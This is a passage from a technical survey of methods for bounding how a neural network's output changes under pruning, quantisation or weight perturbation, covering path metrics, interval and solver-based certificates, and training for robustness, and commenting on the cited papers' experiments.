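| Three-pass bound | 1.26 | about 1.17 |
| Output change | up to 1.26 | typically 0.01 |

The path metric halves the bound in the random case because increases and decreases along the same path partly offset each other. The bound is still about 60 times the typical output change, because the metric adds up absolute values, which ignores cancellation between different paths, and counts paths that are inactive for the given input. Most of the improvement disappears when the metric has to be replaced by the three-pass bound.

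Gonon and colleagues give another upper bound on the path metric for cases where the exact formula does not apply. They rescale both networks so that the absolute values of each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias sum to 1, then multiply the largest remaining weight difference by a factor that depends on width, depth and the smaller path norm. Rescaling does not change the bound, but the bound can be loose. When all the weights rise in the ten-neuron network, it gives about 33 instead of 1.26.

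For plain feed-forward networks without biases, they prove that the path metric is never larger than their general bound based on the largest weight change. The path-based bound still grows with depth. Gonon and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for a network with one output, the path norm equals the product of the layers' largest row sums after the best rescaling, so much of the looseness remains when a network's neurons are already well balanced.

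Their measurements on ResNet-18 suggest that the path norm of a trained classifier can be enormous. They calculated a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. The bound is proportional to the path norm, and on ImageNet it was about 30 orders of magnitude too large. Pruning the network reduced the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude. The bound does not measure output change, but its other factors are much too small to explain why it is so large. If the path norm were 10^30, pruning away even 1% of it would give a path metric of 10^28, which is too large to be a useful limit on the change in output.

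### Input sensitivity

The path norm is also an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, because the sum of absolute output changes is at most the path norm times the largest change in any input entry. Pruning can never increase the path norm, although it can increase a layer's spectral norm. For other weight changes, the new path norm is at most the old one plus the path metric between the old and new weights.

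The Lipschitz constant can still jump. It does so in the earlier example, where ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + ey), even though the path metric between the two networks is only e and the path norm rises from 2 to 2 + e.

### Choosing which weights to prune

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, so rescaling can change which weights it removes. Gonon and colleagues propose scoring each weight by the sum of the absolute products of all paths through it. This score is how much the path norm falls when only that weight is set to zero, and it does not change under rescaling.

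For example, take the network 10 × ReLU(0.1x) + 0.5 × ReLU(0.5x). Magnitude pruning removes the weight 0.1 first, which lowers the output at x = 1 by 1. The path score is 1 for each weight of the first neuron and 0.25 for each weight of the second. Pruning either weight of the second neuron lowers the output at x = 1 by only 0.25.

The sum of the pruned weights' scores, times the usual input factor, bounds the output change. This sum may count a path several times if the path loses more than one weight, so subtracting the pruned network's path norm from the original network's gives a smaller bound. One backward pass computes all the scores, since each equals the weight times the derivative of the path norm with respect to that weight.

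To test the method, Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, reaching 67.7% accuracy. They pruned the chosen share of weights in one step, reset the remaining weights to their values after epoch 5, and retrained for 85 epochs. In some runs they first rescaled channels inside the network's blocks, choosing a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096 at random for each channel.

| Weights pruned | Path scores | Magnitude | Magnitude, after rescaling |
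|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

The path scores select the same weights with or without rescaling, so one column covers both cases. Pruning by path scores is 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary magnitude pruning at every level, a small gap given that the training settings had been chosen for magnitude pruning. Path scores have a large advantage only after rescaling by factors far more extreme than ordinary training is likely to produce. For a network that hasn't been rescaled, the experiment gives no accuracy reason to switch from magnitude pruning.

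The pruning experiment also does not test whether the bound is tight. Gonon and colleagues compare accuracies after retraining, which changes the remaining weights too, and they do not compare the path metric with the output change caused by pruning. To be useful for pruning, the scores only need to rank the weights sensibly, which they can do even if the bound is many orders of magnitude too large.

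The calculation is fast. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, computing the path norm of ResNet-18 took 15 milliseconds, and computing path scores for all its weights took 32. Computing magnitude scores took 3.2 milliseconds. An ordinary forward pass took 3.6 milliseconds for one image and 142 for a batch of 128. Computing path scores took 14 milliseconds for AlexNet and 61 for VGG16, two older and larger image classifiers.

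### Related work and quantisation

Researchers used distances between path products before this theorem. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes Path-SGD, a 2015 training method that limits how far the path products, rather than the weights, move at each step. Lebeurrier and colleagues use path products to choose a rescaling before training starts. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 1.5 times as many epochs as their method to reach the same accuracy.

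Gonon and colleagues name quantisation as an area for further work, and there seems to be no published method that chooses rounded weights to minimise the path metric. Such a method would have to handle weights that move in both directions, and the two-pass formula gives no guarantee in that case.

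## Computing worst-case error with solvers and intervals

A norm-based bound uses only a few numbers per layer, so it must cover the worst network consistent with those numbers. A solver uses the individual weights, so it can account for which neurons can be active on the given inputs and how the original network's activations relate to the perturbed network's.

In the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 100 × ReLU(x − 5), with x between 0 and 1, rounding the 100 to 90 does not change the output, because the second neuron is always off. The layer-by-layer bound on the output change is still 64 at x = 1, because it multiplies the layer error of 10 by the largest activations possible given the norms and biases.

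Relating the two networks can tighten the error bound even when every neuron is on. If f(x) = 2x and f′(x) = 2.1x for x in [0, 1], their outputs lie in [0, 2] and [0, 2.1]. Based on these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 2.1. But both networks receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1.

### Propagating intervals

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of the methods that use the individual weights. It replaces each weight and activation with a range that is certain to contain it, and computes these ranges layer by layer. For example, if a weight lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the activation it multiplies lies in [1.8, 2.2], the extremes of their product occur at the ends of the ranges. The four products of the endpoints are 1.62, 1.98, 1.98 and 2.42, so the product lies in [1.62, 2.42].

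A neuron adds up such ranges. If its second input has a weight in [−0.6, −0.4] and an activation in [0.8, 1.2], their product lies in [−0.72, −0.32]. Adding this to the first input's product and a bias of −1 gives a sum in [−0.1, 1.1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1.1]. At the last layer, the prediction is safe if the predicted class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score.

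When all the weights in a layer have the same tolerance, the interval calculation takes about two matrix products per layer, compared with one for an ordinary forward pass. It can therefore run on large networks, and it often gives a tighter bound than norms. In the earlier example, the network has ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, and every weight can move by 0.01. If all the weights are 0.2, intervals bound the output change at 1.26, and row sums give the same bound. If the weights are 0.2 or −0.2 at random and every input is 1, many neurons stay off however the weights move, and the interval bound is roughly 0.15. The typical change under random weight errors is only about 0.01.

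Much of the remaining gap comes from intervals discarding the relationships between numbers. Suppose two neurons each pass on the same activation, which lies in [1.8, 2.2], and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.4, 0.4] because it treats the two copies as unrelated.

### Products of two unknowns

If the weights are fixed, a neuron's sum is a linear function of its inputs. A solver can then describe a ReLU network exactly, using linear inequalities and one yes-or-no variable for each neuron that might be on or off. This is a mixed-integer linear programme. For the neuron above, whose sum y lies between −0.1 and 1.1, the output h and the switch z satisfy

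h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ 1.1z, h ≤ y + 0.1(1 − z).

Setting z = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting z = 1 forces h to equal y. The solver searches over combinations of switch settings and discards groups of them once it can show that none contains the worst case. The search can still take exponential time.

Uncertain weights add a further difficulty. The product of an unknown weight w and an unknown activation h is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either one while the other stays fixed, but not in both together. Linear inequalities cannot describe it exactly. A standard remedy, the McCormick relaxation, encloses the product p between planes. For the ranges in the worked step these are

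p ≥ 0.9h + 1.8w − 1.62 and p ≥ 1.1h + 2.2w − 2.42,

p ≤ 1.1h + 1.8w − 1.98 and p ≤ 0.9h + 2.2w − 1.98.

At w = 1 and h = 2, the planes confine the product to [1.98, 2.02], whereas the interval alone gives [1.62, 2.42]. A solver can tighten the planes' bounds by splitting the ranges and treating each piece separately. Halving both ranges reduces the largest gap between a plane and the true product from 0.02 to 0.005, but each split adds cases to solve.

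Bilinear terms, which are products of two unknowns, appear when a layer with uncertain weights receives uncertain activations, either because an earlier layer has also changed or because the input varies. They do not appear if only one layer changes and the input is fixed, because the activations reaching that layer are known. They also do not appear if both networks are given, because all the weights are known.

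Products of uncertain weights and uncertain activations also appear in each training step after someone tampers with a network's training data. *A Bilinear Mixed Integer Programming Formulation for Precise Certified Bounds* (2024) keeps these products in the optimisation problem. It argues that earlier methods, which enclosed the possible weights in intervals or other polytopes, overestimate so much that their bounds can diverge during training.

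### Every quantiser up to a given error

*Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies the bilinear approach to rounding. It bounds the largest discrepancy between a network and any quantised version whose rounding stays within a chosen limit. The limit applies to inputs and activations as well as weights, so bilinear terms appear from the first layer onwards.

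An engineer can use such a guarantee before choosing a quantiser, because it covers rounding to nearest, rounding down and methods that offset earlier errors, provided that each stays within the limit. But it must also cover the most harmful combination of errors, so for the earlier 512 by 512 layer it has to allow for a layer error of 256 steps instead of the typical 13.

Solving the bilinear problem gives provable bounds but is too slow to repeat throughout training, so Dang and colleagues also developed a faster method based on intervals. Interval training usually computes the range of every class score at each step, then calculates the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. Reducing this loss favours weights that keep the ranges narrow and the correct class's score highest.

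The result is a guaranteed accuracy, the share of examples in a dataset that every network in the family classifies correctly. Dang and colleagues tested several architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They obtained non-trivial guaranteed accuracies on several of them, and training with intervals significantly improved robustness to quantisation. "Non-trivial" is a modest standard, but the norm-based bounds for pretrained classifiers such as ResNet18 did not meet it. Those classifiers were not trained to keep the bounds small, so we cannot tell from these results which kind of bound is tighter on the same network.

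The guarantee covers a finite dataset. High guaranteed accuracy on test images suggests that most similar images will be safe too, but each new image needs its own check.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, also train with intervals, but to protect against changes to the input. They point out that a floating-point network proven robust can become vulnerable after quantisation, so they certify the quantised network itself. Their certificate covers the input sensitivity of one quantised network, while the guarantee of Dang and colleagues compares the original network with many possible quantised ones.

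### Linear bounds on the scores

Linear bounds can preserve some of the relationships that intervals lose, without a search over which neurons are on or off. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses them to find an ε such that no weight change of size up to ε can alter the predicted class at a given input.

Suppose that only layer N changes. The activations h entering it are known, so each neuron's sum can shift by at most ε times the sum of their absolute values. Some neurons may now be either on or off. For a neuron whose sum y lies between −0.1 and 1.1, Weng and colleagues enclose ReLU between two parallel lines:

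0.917y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ 0.917(y + 0.1).

The slope is 1.1 / 1.2, the upper limit divided by the width of the range. A neuron that is certainly on or certainly off needs no approximation. The method works backwards from each class score, replacing every uncertain ReLU with whichever line gives a safe bound for the sign of the weight that follows it. The result is a pair of linear functions of the changed weights, one below the score and one above. Their extremes have a closed form:

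value at the original weights ± ε × (sum of absolute coefficients) × (sum of absolute activations entering layer N).

The margin bound of Tsai and colleagues also starts with the activations entering the changed layer, but then multiplies by row sums. The linear method adds signed contributions before taking absolute values, so those with opposite signs can cancel. For the earlier output that subtracts two copies of one activation, the linear method gives exactly 0.

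The lines depend on ε because a larger weight change makes more neurons uncertain. Weng and colleagues therefore use bisection to find the largest ε for which the predicted class is guaranteed to keep the highest score, repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

If two layers change, the activations reaching the later one are uncertain. Weng and colleagues apply the linear method up to that layer and use intervals from there on. This avoids bilinear optimisation but again discards the relationships between neurons.

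The printed formula for the lower end of these intervals has a sign error: it adds ε times the midpoint of the activation range instead of subtracting it. For a weight of 1 with ε = 0.1 and an activation in [1.8, 2.2], the printed formula gives a lower limit of 1.98, although the product can be as small as 1.62. Subtracting the term gives 1.58, a valid bound that is only slightly loose.

To see how large the certified limits are, Weng and colleagues compared them with the weight changes made by an existing attack on ten-layer networks. The attack changes weights in the last four layers so that chosen images receive wrong labels while other images keep their labels. The table shows the attack's largest weight change in each layer beside the certified limit.

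| Layer | Certified limit, MNIST | Attack, MNIST | Certified limit, CIFAR-10 | Attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |

In the MNIST network, the attack's change is about nine times the certified limit in the last layer and 21,000 times the limit in layer 7. The attack may use larger changes than necessary, so these ratios can overstate how loose the certificate is. Both values shrink toward earlier layers, which Weng and colleagues interpret as evidence that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack results support this only weakly on MNIST, where the attack's changes shrink by less than half between layers 10 and 7 while the certified limit shrinks about 4,000-fold. Most of that fall probably comes from the lines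 becoming looser as they pass through more layers, which Weng and colleagues also note.

If the weights in each of these layers ranged from −0.2 to 0.2, rounding to nearest would stay within the MNIST limits with 5 bits in layer 10, 10 in layer 9, 13 in layer 8 and 17 in layer 7.

Weng and colleagues also used the certified limits to guide quantisation. For each layer, they took the median limit over 100 training images and looked for rounded weights that reduced the training loss while staying within that distance of the originals. For an eight-layer network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the constraint improved test accuracy by around 10%. The exact limit had little effect on accuracy until it became very loose. A six-layer network with 6-bit weights scored 83.0% with the largest limit found among the images and 76.1% with ten times that limit.

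The certificate does not apply to these quantised networks. A median limit is too large for about half the images, and a limit for one layer does not cover changes in all layers. The networks' 4-bit format also has only nine values, so ordinary trained weights could not all lie within a few millionths of one of those values. In early layers with limits that small, the constraint can only bring the rounded weights closer to the originals.

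### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, compare two known networks over a whole box of inputs. The changed network may also receive a rounded input x′ in place of x. Their bound has the form

‖f(x) − f′(x′)‖² ≤ c_0 + c_1‖x‖² + c_2‖x′‖² + c_3‖x − x′‖²,

where the method chooses the four non-negative constants to make a weighted sum of them as small as possible.

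Quadratic constraints, which involve products of at most two quantities, describe the networks. For a ReLU neuron with sum y and output h, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h(h − y) = 0. Only h = ReLU(y) satisfies all three. Other constraints describe the box of inputs and link neurons across the two networks, so the calculation can use similarities between the networks.

If a weighted sum of the constraints shows that the squared error never exceeds the proposed bound, the bound holds for every input in the box. Finding the weights and the four constants is a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. A solver can find the optimum without searching over on-off patterns. The bound may still be loose, because a smaller bound can be true even if no such sum proves it.

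The tests used random, untrained networks with one input between −1 and 1, one output and ten neurons per hidden layer. The quantised versions had a step of 0.25. Each row below is an average over 100 networks. The published figures are logarithms of squared errors, converted here into ratios of distances.

| Hidden layers | Bound divided by actual error, typical input | Same ratio where the bound is closest | Time |
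|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 s |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 s |
| 3 | 10 | 3.8 | 20 s |
| 4 | 20 | 7.0 | 88 s |

With four hidden layers, the semidefinite bound is already 20 times the error at a typical input. Norm-based bounds on deep classifiers are far looser, with gaps of many orders of magnitude, but this comparison favors the semidefinite method because its test networks have at most 40 hidden neurons. Li, Drummond and Duncan also bounded the effect of removing eight of the 20 neurons in another random network.

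Running time is the main obstacle. For n neurons, time grows in proportion to n⁶ and memory in proportion to n⁴, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. A network with 40 neurons takes 88 seconds, so at this rate one with 400 would take almost three years.

The paper lists the quantiser as slope-restricted, meaning that the ratio of output change to input change stays within fixed limits. This is wrong, because the quantiser is a step function and the ratio has no upper limit near a jump. The mistake does not affect the quantisation bound, because the proof uses only the constraints that the rounded value lies between zero and the original value and that it differs from the original by no more than one step. Both constraints hold for rounding towards zero. Rounding to nearest would need a different version of the first, since it can turn 0.2 into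 0.25. Weight rounding needs no constraint of this kind, because the solver receives the rounded weights as known numbers.

A later paper, *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (Drummond, Turner and Duncan, 2024), defines slope restriction by comparing pairs of inputs and omits the quantiser from its list. It also turns the check into a design method, using a semidefinite programme to choose the weights of a smaller network that minimise a bound on its worst-case difference from the large one. The same calculation gives both the compressed network and its error bound.

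### Comparing a network with its compressed twin

Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins*, ask which of two networks has the larger margin near a given image. They define a margin as the ratio of two class probabilities. Its logarithm is the difference between the two scores before the softmax, so comparing the networks reduces to bounding

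(score of class i − score of class j in one network) − (the same difference in the other).

Baninajjar and colleagues place both networks in one linear programme with a shared input and enclose each uncertain ReLU with linear inequalities. The resulting bounds on the difference between the networks' outputs hold for every image whose pixels are all within a small distance of the original's. Leaving out yes-or-no variables makes the calculation fast but may make the bounds loose. Analysing the networks separately and subtracting the ranges gave consistently wider bounds because, as in the example of 2x and 2.1x, it ignores that both receive the same input. The gap between the two methods was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

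The networks had seven layers of 200 neurons each. On a laptop with an eight-core processor, comparing an original network with its pruned or quantised version took about 15 seconds per image on MNIST and 33 on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 0.001. Allowing changes of up to 0.01 raised the times to 18 and 44 seconds.

A comparison counts as verified if one network's margin over every wrong class is provably larger than the other's throughout the neighbourhood. The original network usually had more verified comparisons in its favour than the pruned or quantised version. Exceptions included 16-bit floating point on MNIST and 8-bit integers on CIFAR-10. Baninajjar and colleagues conclude that compression tends to weaken decisions, and dispute earlier findings that it preserves or improves robustness.

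The margins do not fully support this conclusion. If one network's margins are larger throughout a neighbourhood, it classifies correctly wherever the other does, but a smaller margin does not imply more mistakes. Halving all the weights and biases in the last layer halves every margin without changing the predicted classes or the distances to the decision boundaries. The certified radius depends on the margin relative to the network's sensitivity, and this comparison measures only the margin.

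The method can still find differences that separate robustness checks miss. Baninajjar and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with two trained to resist attacks, each with six layers of 500 neurons. For pixel changes of up to 0.001, separate checks certified 100% accuracy for all three, but the direct comparison found no image on which the ordinary network had the larger margins. When the allowed pixel change rose to 0.01, the ordinary network's certified accuracy fell to 89%, while the other two stayed at 99%.

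Bounds on the margin difference can also extend a robustness guarantee from one network to the other, as described earlier for pruned networks.

### Exact checks and their approximations

Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, write a logical formula stating that some weights within a distance δ of the originals change the output by more than a chosen amount, or change the predicted class. They check the formula with dReal, a satisfiability solver for formulas over real numbers. If dReal reports that no solution exists, the network is robust to every weight change within δ. If it reports a possible solution, the formula is guaranteed to hold only to within a small numerical tolerance, so the result may be a false alarm.

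One of their examples is small enough to solve by hand. It predicts the sex of a cat from two measurements, H and W, using the sign of

−3.515 + 0.0758H + 1.181W,

with a positive value meaning male. For H = 10 and W = 2.7, the value is 0.432. If each coefficient can move by δ, the value can fall by at most δ × (1 + 10 + 2.7) = 13.7δ. The prediction is therefore safe for δ below 0.0315, and a quantisation step of up to 0.063 cannot change it. A solver becomes necessary once hidden neurons multiply uncertain weights by uncertain activations. The other examples were two small networks with two inputs each, which classified Olympic athletes. In these tests, ReLU gave more robust networks than linear activations did.

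Murthy and colleagues distinguish checks at one input from checks over a box of inputs. Requiring every input in the box to keep its class is usually too strict, because almost any weight change moves the decision boundary slightly and changes the class of inputs near it. They therefore also define a version that ignores inputs whose original output is within σ of the boundary, and search for the σ needed for this version to hold.

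Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, use a similar idea to correct a deployed network. They compute an upper limit on a given quantised network's confidence on any input that it classifies differently from the original network. Only results with confidence at or below this limit can differ from the original's.

A small example from their paper shows how such a disagreement arises. For an input of (x, 0), class A scores ReLU(0.9x − 0.63) and class B scores 0.01. At x = 0.7, A scores 0, so the original network predicts B. On a 4-bit grid with a step of 1/15, the input 0.7 becomes 11/15 and the weight 0.9 becomes 14/15. The sum inside A's ReLU rises to 0.054, which rounds to 1/15, or 0.067, so the quantised network predicts A. At x = 0.8, A scores 0.09 in the original network and 0.133 in the quantised one, so both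 predict A. The quantised network's wrong prediction at 0.7 leads by only 0.057, compared with 0.123 for its correct prediction at 0.8.

Finding the limit requires a search over all possible inputs, not just those in a test set. Rounded activations make this harder because an 8-bit ReLU has 256 linear pieces instead of two. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use two binary variables per neuron to mark the ends of its range, and enclose the step-shaped graph between them in a parallelogram. Where the loss of precision is small, they use a simpler enclosure without these variables. They also add linear constraints that tie each quantised neuron to its counterpart in the original network. The enclosures can make the limit higher than necessary, so the method sends some inputs for correction unnecessarily, but it never misses a disagreement between the two networks.

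The correction reruns a doubtful input on networks with more and more bits until the class is certain. In tests on MNIST, two tabular datasets and ACAS-Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, this guaranteed the same class as the original network on every input and reduced computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. Ordinary quantisation reduced computation by a further factor of 1.4, but classified some test inputs differently from the original. In one ACAS-Xu case study, the corrected network reproduced the original's flight paths, while the paths from ordinary quantised networks deviated by 65.83 miles.

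For devices that cannot store a high-precision network, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen combine several low-precision networks and flag any result that is still doubtful. The combined networks agreed with the original network on 99.994% of test inputs and reduced resource use by a factor of 4.1. Results that agree can still be wrong, because the method also reproduces the original network's mistakes.

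### Coverage and size limits

The methods answer different questions, so a fast one cannot always replace a slow one.

| Work | Inputs covered | Weights covered | What it guarantees | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murthy and colleagues | one input or a box | every change up to δ | output change or same class | classifiers with two inputs |
| Weng and colleagues | one input | every change up to ε | same class | ten-layer image classifiers |
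| Li, Drummond and Duncan | a box | one known pair | limit on output change | up to 40 hidden neurons |
| Baninajjar and colleagues | a small box around an image | one known pair | limits on margin difference | up to six layers of 500 neurons |
| Dang and colleagues | a finite dataset | every quantised version within a limit | accuracy | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | all inputs | one known pair | same class above a confidence limit | MNIST, ACAS-Xu and tabular classifiers |

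One of the two 2025 methods extends guarantees to all quantisers and the other to all inputs, but both still use small images or a few measurements as inputs. The largest direct comparison of two networks involves about 3,000 neurons, while some single layers of ResNet18 have hundreds of thousands of activations.

Interval methods take less time to run than the solver, but the error they compute still grows with depth. The average row sum in ResNet18 was 44, so the ranges can widen by about that factor per layer unless many neurons stay off. Training that keeps the ranges narrow can reduce this growth, but it has to happen before the engineer needs the guarantee.

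Language models are also difficult because attention multiplies activations by other activations, which produces bilinear terms whenever the input varies, even if every weight is known.

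## Training networks to tolerate weight changes

Retraining a network can make it less sensitive to later weight changes. In the layer-by-layer bound, each layer contributes the product of its input vector's length, its layer error, and the amplification by later layers. Limiting the layers' norms reduces the amplification, and better quantisation levels reduce the layer error. The training loss can also include a penalty on the sum of all the layers' contributions. Training with added noise or rounding uses the network's actual errors instead of a bound.

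### Judging a gain by the margin

Any method that rewards small weights can lower the product bound without making the network's decisions more robust. In the three-layer example without biases, where every layer has s = 2, halving every weight lowers the bound from 8 to 1. It also divides every score and margin by 8, so no decision boundary moves.

A better measure is the ratio

margin / (√2 × bound on the output change).

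If it exceeds 1, the weight change cannot alter the predicted class. In the example it starts at 4 / (√2 × 1.261) = 2.24. What halving the weights does to it depends on the source of the error:

| | Bound on output change | Margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, e = 0.1 | 1.261 | 4 | 2.24 |
| Halved weights, e = 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| Halved weights, e = 0.1 | 0.331 | 0.5 | 1.07 |

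The middle row describes rounding on a grid fitted to the largest weight, because the step shrinks along with the weights. The last row describes noise of a fixed size, for which the bound on the output change falls by almost three quarters while the network becomes much easier to disturb.

When the bound is too loose to use, measured changes in the difference between two scores can replace it, without the factor √2. The result covers only the weight changes and inputs tested. The share of test inputs with a ratio above 1 is more informative than the average ratio, which can hide inputs with small margins.

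### Keeping each layer's norm near 1

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss + (β/2) × sum over layers of ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the norm is the Frobenius norm, each layer's term equals the sum of (σ² − 1)² over its singular values σ, plus a constant that depends only on the matrix's shape. A layer with singular values 2 and 0.5 therefore incurs 9 + 0.56. The penalty pulls large singular values down to 1 and small ones up to 1, so it also keeps the condition number low.

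This can reduce the worst-case amplification without shrinking the weights. The 512 by 512 layer of independent normal weights used earlier has a spectral norm of 2, but it roughly preserves the length of a typical vector. An orthogonal matrix with the same dimensions has weights of about the same typical size, but it preserves the length of every vector exactly, so its spectral norm is 1. Ordinary signals are about as strong in both, so the margin need not fall. With the independent-error estimate of 0.37 for 4-bit rounding, replacing three of the random layers with orthogonal ones lowers the bound on the output change from 5.3 to 1.37³ − 1 = 1.57.

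The penalty controls sensitivity less tightly in convolutional layers because Lin and colleagues, following earlier work, apply it to the kernel reshaped into a matrix. With a 3 by 3 kernel, each pixel appears in up to nine patches, so the norm of the full convolution can be up to three times that of the reshaped kernel. Skip connections also need a change, because adding a block's input to its output can double the signal. Lin and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, which cannot amplify a difference between inputs if the block doesn't.

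Lin and colleagues round the activations, not the weights, in their experiments, and they measure the effect of attacks on the input. The experiments therefore test how the penalty affects input sensitivity, and its benefit for weight errors is still only inferred from the bound. The work was motivated by a measurement on 128 CIFAR-10 images. After the first convolutional layer, 3-bit rounding reduced the relative difference between clean and attacked activations when pixels changed by small amounts, but increased it when they changed by more than 3/255. Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary networks amplify small input changes until they are large enough for rounding to make them worse.

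The table shows the accuracy of a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer image classifier, with and without the penalty at β = 0.001. The attack takes one gradient step and changes each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Activations | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
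| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

The penalty does not reduce clean accuracy here, and it almost removes the effect of precision. Lin and colleagues also credit rounding with making the penalised network more robust than its full-precision version. That part of the gain is only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, with no clear pattern across bit widths, whereas the penalty alone accounts for 9.8 points. At 4 bits, strengthening the penalty raised accuracy under attack until about β = 0.002, after which accuracy slowly declined.

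One-step attacks are weak, and the results were different under PGD, which takes many steps. In a test with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 only from 1% to 4%. Against PGD attacks designed on a separate network, accuracy fell from 64% to 50%, which contradicts the paper's statement that the method consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks. The penalty was more useful alongside adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. In that setting, it raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50% and clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.5%.

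Song and colleagues reported in 2020 that their own implementation did worse than the published results, and that the penalty took too much computation in deeper and wider networks. According to *Improving security as artificial intelligence moves to smartphones*, an MIT news article about the work, the team still planned to try larger datasets and more kinds of models.

Pauli and colleagues train with a semidefinite bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is tighter than a bound from separate layer norms because it accounts for how the layers fit together. Their method keeps two copies of the weights, one that reduces the training loss and one that satisfies the bound, and each round of training pulls them closer. The user can either penalise the square of the bound or fix its value in advance. A fixed value holds throughout training, but only for the constrained copy, so that is the copy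 to deploy. Every round requires solving a semidefinite programme, and Pauli and colleagues note that the fit generally worsens as the limit tightens.

A later weight change can break any of these limits. The changed network's product bound stays at or below C if each layer l is trained to a norm of at most C^(1/L) − e_l, which leaves room for the error e_l. For three layers with errors of 0.1 and a target of 8, a norm of at most 1.9 per layer is enough.

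### Penalising the bound on the output change

Tsai and colleagues put their margin bound directly into the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × (largest bound on the margin change) + μ × (sum of the layers' largest row and column sums).

The λ term covers every factor in the bound: the activations entering each layer, the allowed weight change and the later row sums. The μ term reduces amplification for any input. Tsai and colleagues include it because, in their theory, small row and column sums narrow the gap between training and test accuracy under weight changes.

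Adding the bound to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, makes sense because a weight change that shifts every margin by at most η raises the cross-entropy by at most η. With λ = 1 and a valid bound, the sum of the first two terms would be an upper limit on the loss of the worst changed network. Tsai and colleagues' best model used λ = 0.0125, so its training loss was not guaranteed to be such a limit. A much larger λ may be impractical because the bound can be large even for small weight changes. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, those of a typical MNIST digit add up to about 100, so weight changes of 0.01 can shift each first-layer sum by about 1, before any amplification.

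The main test used MNIST and a network without biases whose four layers had 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons. To attack the weights, Tsai and colleagues took 200 gradient steps that increased the loss, keeping every weight within a distance ε of its original value. They plotted accuracy against ε, and the area under the curve was about twice as large for the best model as for the standard one. A separate table gives accuracies at individual values of ε:

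| ε | Standard training | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.02 | 8.9% | 39.6% |

The improvement is large but may be overstated. Accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points between the last two rows, though doubling the allowed weight change should reduce it more. The attack may have stalled before finding the worst weights, in which case the true accuracy is lower.

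Tsai and colleagues also compared their loss with training on attacked weights. The network trained that way scored between 10% and 14% at every ε they tested. Guessing among ten digits scores about 10%, so the network had apparently failed to learn, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well a working version would do.

Rounding the weights to 2 bits reduced the standard network's accuracy by 85.1 percentage points, to at most 14.9%, which is not far above guessing. The network trained with the added terms lost 28.7 points, about a third as much, but that loss would still rule out most uses.

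Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, achieved much of what the μ term did. In experiments with 1,000 training images, Tsai and colleagues replaced the μ term with weight decay and kept the λ term. The best accuracy was 75.1% with the μ term and 74.7% with weight decay at ε = 0.001, and 61.3% and 58.1% respectively at ε = 0.002.

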